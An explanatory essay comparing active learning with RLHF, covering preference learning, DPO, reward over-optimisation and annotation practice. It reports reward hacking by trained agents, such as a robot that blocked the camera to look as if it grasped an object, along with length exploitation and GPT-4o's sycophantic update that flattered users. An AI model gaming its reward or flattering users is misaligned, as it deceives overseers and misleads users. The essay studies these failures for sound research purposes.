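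The annotator's choice about the kettle affects the assistant only through the reward model. If that choice raised the scores of replies that offer a concrete next step, a similar reply about a late parcel will also score higher, although nobody has read it. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, the policy generated 2 million outputs during training, while the reward model was trained on at most 60,000 human choices. That is more than 30 outputs per choice, rising to 400 in the style experiments with 5,000 choices.

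A refund label also affects predictions about other messages, but the firm uses those predictions only to sort its mail. In RLHF, the reward model's predictions are used to train a second model, the assistant, so a systematic mistake in the reward model causes a recurring fault in the assistant's responses.

### The 2017 experiments with robots and Atari games

Researchers had trained agents from preferences before 2017, but only on small problems, often with hand-made features. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent both the policy and the reward. Reviewers for NIPS (2017), which published the paper, disagreed about how new this was. One called it a trivial extension of earlier methods, while another expected it to get a lot of attention.

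The system ran three processes at the same time:

1. The policy acted in a game or a physics simulation, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained it to maximise the predicted reward.
2. A selection procedure picked pairs of short clips from the policy's recent behaviour and sent them to a person.
3. The reward model trained on the comparisons collected so far.

The processes ran asynchronously, so the agent could keep practising while a person was still deciding. The drawback was that the reward changed during training, so Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, which work fairly well under a changing reward.

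Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The reward model scored every moment of a clip, and the sum of those scores served as r(A) or r(B) in the Bradley-Terry formula. Annotators could also answer "tie", which counted as half a vote for each clip, or "can't tell", in which case the system discarded the pair. Annotators worked from a one- or two-sentence task description and took three to five seconds per comparison on average.

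Christiano and colleagues changed the formula to assume a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random. Under the original formula, accidentally choosing the lower-scored option in a pair with a score gap of 10 would produce a loss of about 10. With the change, the predicted probability of either answer never falls below 0.05, so the loss on a single comparison never exceeds 3.0.

They also hid anything that might reveal the goal. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens and kept robot runs going after the robot fell over, because ending a run there would have given the agent information about the task.

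The experiments covered eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each task has a built-in reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure its success. For most runs, they used a simulated annotator that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. They then repeated the experiments with people, mostly contractors, but only once per task.

On the robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on the task with a four-legged robot called Ant. There, human comparisons did clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

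With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the learned reward worked slightly better than the true one. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it also gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to success. One reviewer found this explanation unsatisfying, since a simulated annotator passes on only part of the information in the true reward.

The Atari results with 5,500 human comparisons were more mixed. On most games, human comparisons worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. In Enduro, a driving game where an agent rarely overtakes by chance, training on human comparisons beat ordinary reinforcement learning because annotators rewarded any progress towards passing a car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* also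 lists Breakout as a failure.

The researchers then tried goals that had no reward function, and gave the feedback themselves. A simulated one-legged robot learned from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to do repeated backflips and land upright. Another simulated robot learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg. In the racing game Enduro, a car learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

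According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflip policy practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. The person compared 900 pairs of clips, each about 1.5 seconds long, and so saw about 45 minutes of footage, or roughly 1% of the behaviour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but the resulting backflip was less elegant. OpenAI also reported that a robot meant to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to help people judge depth.

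### Removing parts of the method

Christiano and colleagues tested six more versions of the method, each with one part changed. All used the simulated annotator, with 700 comparisons on the robotics tasks and 5,500 on Atari, or 5,000 on Atari when all the labels were collected at the start.

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| Random queries | The system picked pairs of clips at random instead of by disagreement |
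| No ensemble | One reward model instead of several, with pairs also picked at random |
| No online queries | All comparisons came from the start of training |
| No regularisation | They removed one of the safeguards against overfitting |
| No segments | Annotators compared single moments instead of clips (robotics only) |
| Target | The reward model learned from each clip's true total reward instead of comparisons |

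Christiano and colleagues tested active learning in the first version of this method. The full method trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons, much like the committees in active learning. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, then sent people the pairs on which the three models' predictions varied most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation and report that on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. Difficult questions can't explain this result, because the annotator was simulated and strange clips don't confuse a simulated annotator. Three models may be too few for a good estimate of uncertainty.

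A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) went back to choosing pairs at random in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, because selecting them by disagreement had brought no improvement and had slowed the reward model's training.

The version without an ensemble also used random pairs, so the fair comparison is with the random version rather than the full method. Early experiments had suggested that both the ensemble and the regularisation helped, but the discussion of the six versions includes no conclusion about either.

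Collecting all the labels at the start harmed training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, probably because an untrained agent mostly misses the ball, and early clips therefore show many misses and very few points won.

The normal method avoided this by collecting comparisons throughout training. On the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy, and the rest came at a gradually falling rate during training. On Atari, the reward model used only the latest 3,000 labels, so that labels on new behaviour had enough weight. The version that chose pairs at random also collected labels throughout training, so on-policy data can prevent the Pong failure without ranking pairs by how useful they are.

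Getting the same result from single moments instead of clips would have taken far more comparisons. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per second of video. People needed a while to understand what was going on, and beyond that their time grew in proportion to the clip's length. Christiano and colleagues used the shortest clips for which this proportional growth held.

In the last version, comparisons worked much better than true total rewards on the robotics tasks, where the size of the rewards varies a lot and is hard to predict. On Atari, neither was consistently better.

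"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimated that 5,000 Atari labels took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. It concluded that cutting the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns, so choosing comparisons more cleverly would have saved little money. It would save more on a task in which each comparison takes minutes.

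### From games to language models

Comparisons help little if the policy never does anything worth preferring. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which random play makes no progress, Ibarz and colleagues found that preferences alone did not improve the policy. Preferences could improve it once it had learned to imitate recorded human play. Across the games they tested, such demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

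A language model also has a head start, because it already writes readable text before anyone compares its outputs. Ziegler and colleagues started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They scored each output as a whole rather than at every step, and added the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In one experiment the model continued passages from books in a cheerful style, and in another it wrote vivid physical descriptions. After the model was trained on 5,000 human choices, annotators preferred its text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement.

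For these style tasks, labels collected only at the start worked as well as labels collected throughout training. But for summarization, with 60,000 labels in each case, annotators preferred the model trained with continuous collection about two thirds of the time, although runs varied a lot and the researchers could not afford to repeat them. The Pong problem therefore seems to depend on the task. A model that needs only a small change of style may stay close enough to its original outputs for the first batch of labels to remain useful.

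The summaries also show how closely a policy follows what annotators reward. The model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Annotators were told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is easy to check. They even preferred these summaries to human-written ones, which the researchers took as a sign that the annotators were not judging what the researchers had intended.

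Continuous collection was hard to manage. A bug in any part stopped the whole system, and by the time anyone noticed a careless annotator, the reward model might already have trained on that person's labels. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead: collect comparisons, fit the reward model, train the policy with the reward model frozen, then collect more comparisons from the new policy. They added that researchers could then use any batch selection rule from active learning to choose the comparisons, with the policy's outputs as the pool.

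RLHF had made InstructGPT worse at some standard language tests, so OpenAI added a third term to the objective that rewarded the policy for predicting text from its original training data. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time.

### What has changed in the recipe

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how RLHF has since grown into a wider set of methods known as post-training. Some projects skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), while those that keep it have changed nearly every part of the process.

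Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the penalty coefficient β during some runs to keep the policy at a chosen distance from the reference model, but by 2024 most implementations used a simpler, fixed value, according to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). The experiments in that paper set β to 0.05, or to 0.0325 with larger reward models of 70 billion parameters. A lower penalty makes sense there because a better reward model is harder to exploit.

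Many projects have replaced PPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for the policy update. GRPO samples several replies to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average, so it needs no value model. NVIDIA trained its language model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) with GRPO.

That project also used a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning about the replies before scoring them. NVIDIA chose it because several studies had found that such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry scorers and are harder to exploit. NVIDIA trained it partly on human comparisons. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a similar reward model compares every pair of replies that the policy writes to a prompt. For eight replies, the reward model would make 28 comparisons.

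Whether the extra reasoning helps seems to depend on model size. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), models that output only a score outperformed generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but improved little when scaled to 70 billion. The generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

Training on preferences also improves accuracy considerably. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on creative writing, an off-the-shelf model picked the preferred story 60.0% of the time (guessing would give 50%), while a model trained for the task reached 83.2%. However, the preferences came from a simulated annotator, which agreed with human votes only 79% of the time on a separate set of stories.

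Other projects replace the single score with a written rubric, a list of criteria that a good reply should meet. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argue that a bare number is hard to interpret and can't capture the many aspects of a reply's quality. *Rubricon* (2026) used automatically generated rubrics to provide the reward for training a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 health questions. The training used no human comparisons. When graded against rubrics written by human experts, the model's answers to 500 other questions scored higher than those of a model trained with rubrics from the strongest competing method.

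## How the training objectives differ

The refund classifier and the customer assistant both train by improving an average. For the classifier f, the firm wants the lowest possible average of

loss( f(x), y ), over the messages x that customers send and their correct labels y

For the assistant, it wants the highest possible average of

r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), over the messages x that customers send and the replies y that π writes

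The classifier affects only the loss on each message. The assistant also determines which texts enter its average, because training changes what it writes.

Active learning does not change the classifier's objective; it only determines which 2,000 of the 100,000 stored messages get labels. If the firm could afford to label every message, random and active selection would produce the same training set, and active learning would be unnecessary. RLHF would still be useful with unlimited comparisons, because the firm would still have to use them to train a policy that writes good replies.

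### Labels, coverage and tests

An annotator who marks "Where is my parcel?" as a refund request has made a mistake, and a colleague with the guidelines can correct it. If an annotator prefers the longer of two draft apologies about a kettle, there may be nothing to correct, because the comparison accurately records a preference, even if most other annotators would pick the other draft. Training on that comparison can still do harm if the annotator liked the draft for a reason the firm would reject, such as a confident promise that the firm won't keep. In RLHF, the firm therefore has to check what annotators' choices reward as well as whether they work carefully.

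The classifier's labels need to cover the messages customers send, which stay much the same whatever the classifier predicts. (This isn't true of every classifier, since spammers adapt to spam filters.) In RLHF, the comparisons need to cover the replies the policy writes now and the ones it will write after more training. Those later replies depend on the reward model, which is trained on the comparisons. This is probably why the Pong agent failed when all its comparisons came from the start of training.

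A random sample of labelled messages can test every new version of the classifier as long as the mail stays similar. Held-out comparisons only test the reward model on old replies. Each new version of the assistant writes different replies, so someone has to judge those to test it.

### The best policy for a given reward

It is possible to write down exactly which policy maximises the RLHF objective. Take a single customer message, so that x can drop out of the notation. The objective is

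Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where the sums run over all possible replies. Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

−β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets is not a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to 1. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

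β ln Z − β KL(π, π*)

Z does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is smallest. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. Under π*, each reply's probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

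Suppose a customer complains about a late parcel and the assistant has three candidate replies. Reply 1 apologises, reply 2 apologises and explains how to reclaim the delivery fee, and reply 3 promises a full refund. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model gives them scores of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the exponential factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these factors gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which rescale to probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. With β = 0.5, the factors are 1, 7.39 and 54.6, and the probabilities become about 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66.

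Real training only approximates π*, since nobody can list every possible reply and one set of parameters has to serve all messages.

### How a labelling error grows

Now suppose the score of 2 was a mistake because the annotators didn't know that the firm does not refund late parcels. The correct reward for reply 3 is 0.

| Policy | Probability of reply 3 | Average reward according to the reward model | Average true reward |
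|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| β = 1 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 0.27 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.94 | 0.05 |

A little optimisation helps because it also makes the useful reply 2 more likely. With more optimisation, the average score from the reward model keeps rising while the average true reward falls almost to zero. With the correct reward, reply 3 would have had a probability of only 0.03 at β = 0.5.

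If annotators mislabel a kind of message that makes up 10% of the mail, a classifier trained on their labels gets that 10% wrong, but further training does not make customers send more of it. A policy trained on a wrong reward, however, produces more of whatever the reward overrates. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, similarly point out that policy optimisation can amplify a preference model's errors instead of averaging over them.

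The reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, so a single careless one will rarely move a score by 2, but a misunderstanding shared by many annotators could easily do so.

### Over-optimisation in experiments

The last column of the table rises and then falls, which is over-optimisation. Measuring it with people would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a simulated annotator. It labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these and optimised a policy against each one. They then tracked how the gold score changed as the smaller model's score rose.

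With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks where ln d = a/b − 1. Larger reward models left a almost unchanged and lowered b, so the peak came later and was higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

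Gao and colleagues distinguish two main causes. One is noise in the reward model's scores. If the noise and the true reward are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any apparent gain comes from selecting lucky scores, but the true reward still rises. The other cause, which probably explains the decline, is patterns that hold in the training comparisons but not elsewhere. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may favour length without limit, and the policy will write answers far longer than anyone wants. OpenAI had seen this happen in other experiments.

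The gold model can't represent one important source of error, which is people choosing replies that only look right. Kaufmann and colleagues mention the exploitation of errors in human judgement as one point of dispute over whether RLHF can align AI systems with what people want.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

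√( min( ln M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the firm allows. The mathematics resembles picking the best of many random draws, where each further improvement takes far more draws than the last. They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Plain ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact shape is less certain than the steep diminishing returns. The pattern also held, a little less tightly, when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels.

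If the formula is right, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 11%. But the theory assumes that the firm chooses its pairs without any information about their rewards, so active selection could still do better. The experiments also involved no policy training, only picking the best of up to 8,192 sampled replies or reweighting those replies with the same exponential formula as in the late-parcel example.

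### Direct preference optimisation

DPO seems to blur the contrast between the two objectives, because it trains the assistant on a fixed set of comparisons with a supervised loss, much as the firm trains its classifier. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived this loss from the formula for π*. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the best policy:

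r(y) = β ln( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β ln Z

Computing Z would be far too expensive, since it is a sum over every possible reply. The Bradley-Terry formula, however, needs only the difference between two rewards for the same message. The term β ln Z is the same for both replies, so it cancels. If the annotator preferred draft A to draft B, the loss is

−ln sigmoid( β ln( π(A) / π_ref(A) ) − β ln( π(B) / π_ref(B) ) )

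This is the reward model's loss with the policy's log-ratios in place of the scores. The substitution works in the late-parcel example. At β = 1, the best policy makes reply 3 about 3.43 times as likely as before and reply 2 about 1.26 times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are 1.23 and 0.23, and their difference is 1, the same as the gap between the two rewards.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are 0 and the predicted probability of A is 0.5. Training then makes A more likely relative to B, and it makes the largest updates for comparisons that the policy currently orders wrongly. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat RLHF with PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions.

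DPO is not a form of active learning, because it does not determine which pairs people label. A firm could use it with random or selected pairs. DPO's supervised loss makes it more like the refund classifier, but two important differences remain.

The firm uses the finished model to write replies, not to predict which of two replies is better, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured both abilities in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. Policies trained on a fixed set of comparisons picked the preferred reply in 60% to 70% of those comparisons. Policies trained on their own new outputs scored below 50% on the same test but wrote better replies. Among the policies trained on fixed data, accuracy on the comparisons had little correlation with the quality of the writing. By contrast, the firm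 wants the refund classifier to be accurate on representative labels.

The other difference is that the DPO loss depends only on the replies in the dataset, while the policy can also generate replies outside it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* gives an example in which many policies minimise the loss because the comparisons cover the possible answers poorly. The same can happen in the late parcel example. Suppose all the comparisons involve replies 1 and 2, with a reward gap of 1 and β = 1. The loss is then lowest for any policy that makes reply 2 about 1.36 times as likely as reply 1. Probabilities of 0.382, 0.518 and 0.100 for replies 1, 2 and 3 satisfy this, and so do 0.042, 0.058 and 0.900. In RLHF with a reward model, the policy would sometimes generate reply 3 during training, the reward model would score it, and the penalty would discourage raising its probability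 from 0.1 to 0.9. This is a safeguard only if the reward model's estimate for reply 3 is reasonable.

Tang and colleagues' experiments showed a similar effect in practice. The preferred replies in the dataset became less likely during training, most clearly with fixed data. The loss can still improve if the probability of the rejected replies falls even faster. The probability that both kinds of reply lose has to go to replies that are not in the dataset.

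Over-optimisation also occurs with DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for the length of replies did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. Liu and colleagues conclude that a separate reward model can be better when comparisons are scarce or the assumed model of preferences may be wrong, and that DPO is most attractive when the policy can represent people's preferences well.

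### Fixed comparisons or new replies

Offline training uses comparisons collected in advance. In online training, the current policy writes new replies as it learns, and a person or a model compares them.

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared online and offline training using the same loss function, which is closely related to DPO's. A preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled four public datasets in place of human annotators. The offline policies trained directly on these labels. The online policies trained on their own new replies, judged by a smaller preference model that had been trained on the same labels. Both kinds of policy eventually over-optimised, but at the same KL divergence the online policies generally won more often against a fixed strong opponent, and their best results were higher on all four datasets.

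The result is puzzling because the online policies had no additional labels from the simulated annotator. The smaller preference model can't contain more information about preferences than the comparisons it learned from. Tang and colleagues tested several explanations:

- **Wider coverage.** They saved all the data from an online run, shuffled it and trained offline policies on it. This helped little, except on a dataset of chatbot conversations, where it closed much of the gap.
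- **Better replies.** They built an offline dataset in which a strong, fully trained policy had written both replies. Policies trained on it barely improved on the starting model.
- **Larger models.** The gap remained when they increased the size of the policy.

Offline training improved when the replies in the dataset resembled what the starting policy would write. Comparisons seem most useful when they cover replies the policy is likely to produce at that point in its training, so a comparison between two excellent replies is of limited use if the policy would write neither.

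Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, found another part of the explanation. They compared offline DPO with iterative DPO, in which a separate preference model labels new replies over several rounds. Given the same comparisons, the separate preference model judged replies more accurately than the DPO policy did. It was also less prone to memorising noise. When the researchers flipped labels at random, only the DPO policy could memorise them all.

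They then used the separate model's probabilities as softer labels for the original comparisons, without generating any new replies. They judged quality with a model trained on human-written and machine-written dialogues. The table shows win rates averaged over comparisons with the starting model's replies and the dataset's preferred replies.

| Share of labels flipped | Offline DPO | Offline DPO with softer labels | Iterative DPO, third round |
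|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 68% | 73% |
| 30% | 49% | 60% | 54% |
| 45% | 38% | 40% | 11% |

With clean labels, the softer labels closed about half the gap, so new replies probably account for much of the rest. With 45% of labels flipped, iterative DPO won only 17% of contests against the model it had started from. The preference model had learned little of value, so each round trained the policy on more of its mistakes. Offline DPO also did worse with flipped labels, but it had no such feedback loop.

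New replies can also hurt training when the labels are better than this. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small language model supplied the preference labels. Online training did worse than offline training because the policy's replies became less like the texts the small model had learned to judge. Tang and colleagues saw their preference model become less accurate for the same reason, but online training still did better than offline training.

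The case for online training is stronger if people also label the new replies. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case mathematically. C measures how poorly the sampling policy covers the replies that the ideal policy would write, and ε is the remaining error. In the worst case, offline learning needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons, while online DPO needs on the order of C · ln(1/ε). For an error of 0.01, that is 10,000 C against 4.6 C, ignoring constant factors. Online DPO needs fewer comparisons because each round moves the policy closer to the ideal one, which makes its next replies more informative to compare. The proof assumes a simple class of policies, large enough batches and labels that follow the true preferences, so these numbers are not a forecast for a real project.

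### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In an update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the update's changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback.

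The ratings may have been accurate records of which replies users liked. If OpenAI had used them to train a classifier to predict whether users will like a reply, the classifier would have been right to score flattering replies higher. Once the ratings became part of the reward, the same preference for flattery rewarded the model for flattering users more.

A finished policy can be hard to evaluate. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that OpenAI's offline evaluations before the release missed the problem, though some testers thought the model seemed slightly off. The company released it because users responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on live traffic. Those tests measured something close to what the new reward signal had encouraged, so a flattering model was likely to pass them.

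This is OpenAI's own diagnosis. OpenAI released several changes at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings alone.

### Countermeasures and their limits

The simplest protection is a stronger KL penalty or an earlier stop. In the late-parcel example, β = 1 gives a better result than β = 0.5, but the firm can know this only if it knows the true rewards. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not increase the gold score at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests letting KL divergence grow only logarithmically with the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would justify an extra 2.3 units.

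Another option is to collect new comparisons from the current policy and retrain the reward model several times during training. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds b · d · ln k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and under it, more rounds do not reduce the losses from noisy scores.

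A firm can also train several reward models and average their scores, so that a reply has to impress all of them. This works only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use the standard formula for the variance of an average:

variance of the average error = σ² · ( 1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J )

Here J is the number of models, σ² is the variance of each model's error and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With five models and a correlation of 0.6, averaging removes only 32% of the variance. Even an unlimited number of models could not remove more than 40%.

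Active learning could correct errors in the reward by using disagreement between preference models, which can show where more human judgements would help. Formenti and colleagues train two language models, one to write a reply and the other to write an alternative that makes a set of preference models disagree as much as possible. In small experiments with a simulated annotator, this found more comparisons in which the preference models got a clear preference backwards. People could then label those comparisons.

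The method can't find errors that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab prove that detecting such errors requires some measure of quality besides the models' own scores. If none of the annotators knew that the firm doesn't refund late parcels, the reward models trained on their choices may all agree on a high score for reply 3. Someone who knows the refund policy has to read the replies.

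## How the annotation work differs

An annotator can usually tell within seconds whether a message asks for a refund, or within a minute if it means checking the guidelines. Comparing two draft replies takes longer. The annotator has to read the customer's message and both drafts, check what each draft promises, and decide whether a friendlier tone makes up for a missing detail. The two projects differ at most other stages as well:

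| Stage | Refund classifier with active learning | Customer assistant with RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Where items come from | The firm's stored messages, from which a selection rule picks | Customers or annotators supply the messages, and the policy writes the replies |
| What the annotator sees | One message | A message, any earlier conversation, and two or more replies |
| Form of the answer | One class from a fixed list | The preferred reply or a ranking, sometimes with a strength of preference |
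| Guidelines | Definitions of the classes, with rulings on borderline cases | Criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and which of them comes first |
| Quality checks | Agreement with an expert or a second annotator | Screening tests, agreement with the researchers' choices, spot checks |
| When the model retrains | After every batch, because the next selection depends on it | Once, or after each large batch of comparisons |
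| Reuse for the next model | Labels stay valid while the definitions do, but the selection may suit the old model best | Comparisons stay valid, but reveal less about a newer policy's mistakes |

A project that uses active learning inside RLHF has annotators compare replies, but like the refund project, it also has to update a model between batches.

### Recruiting and instructing annotators

The most detailed accounts of RLHF annotation are several years old. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* covers OpenAI's InstructGPT, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) covers an early Anthropic assistant, and *Llama 2* (2023) covers Meta's chat models.

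| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | Mostly customers | Annotators, in open-ended chats | Annotators |
| Replies per judgement | 4 to 9 | 2 at each turn of the chat | 2, from different versions of the model |
| Volume | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | About 162,000 comparisons | 1,418,091 comparisons |
| Comparisons from newer models | A minority | Roughly weekly updates for five weeks | 14 weekly batches |

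OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its researchers on both tasks. The researchers also graded candidates' replies to delicate prompts, and candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

Anthropic chose annotators by spot-checking their writing, not by measuring how often they agreed with its researchers. It guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge replies well, and writing was easier to check. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. When Anthropic later measured agreement, annotators and researchers picked the same reply only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

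OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, which had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the test did not obviously make people's choices more consistent. OpenAI used this second group to see whether people who had not helped train the model also liked its output. Ziegler and colleagues had warned that a test with the original annotators may only show that the model has learned their quirks.

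Annotators did two kinds of work for InstructGPT. They wrote example replies for a first dataset of about 13,000 prompts, which OpenAI used for supervised training, and ranked the model's outputs for the 33,000 prompts that trained the reward model. A third dataset of 31,000 customer prompts needed no annotators because the reward model scored the replies. Meta stopped collecting written replies after 27,540 and decided to put more of its annotation effort into comparisons, because it found in a sample of 180 that the model's own text was often as good as the annotators'.

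The guidelines for InstructGPT changed during the project. Annotators put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. In the refund project, this would be like changing the definition of a refund request between the training set and the test set. OpenAI also stopped asking annotators whether an output was "potentially harmful", because they had to speculate about how someone might use it. It asked more specific questions instead, such as whether the output contained violent content.

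Anthropic mostly let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred replies with broken links. Meta wrote separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and trained a separate reward model for each.

### Collecting comparisons from newer models

OpenAI mostly had annotators compare replies from supervised models. Anthropic and Meta showed annotators replies from newer versions of the assistant as training went on, and Anthropic tested whether this helped. It trained one assistant on about 44,000 comparisons between replies from its first model. It trained another on the same number of comparisons, drawn equally from the first model, a system that usually picked the best of 16 drafts, and the RLHF models. Annotators clearly preferred the second assistant.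 Its training data was both more varied and more recent, so the experiment does not show which difference mattered more.

In RLHF, annotation also gets harder as the model improves. Anthropic's final reward model predicted 74% of annotators' choices between replies from the first model, but 67% of their choices between replies from the RLHF models. At Meta, the share of comparisons that annotators rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply over the 14 batches. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of the choices rated "significantly better", but 54.7% of these near-ties. In active learning, a refund request doesn't become harder to recognise as the classifier improves, although annotators are deliberately sent the harder ones.

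Meta's batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as more annotators joined and worked faster. Annotators wrote fairly simple prompts for the first model and more complex ones later. Meta considered it essential to collect fresh comparisons from the latest model before each new round of training.

Meta still used old comparisons to help train its first reward models while it collected its own data. These came from public datasets with about 1.5 million comparisons, mostly of text from other sources. Meta kept them in the training mixture because they did no visible harm. A firm that replaces its assistant can probably reuse old comparisons too, and spend its annotation budget on the new model's replies.

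### What people compare now

AI judges now supply many of the preferences that people used to provide, and automatic checks cover tasks such as mathematics and code. The experiments in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, used a language model as the judge because human annotation would have been too expensive and slow.

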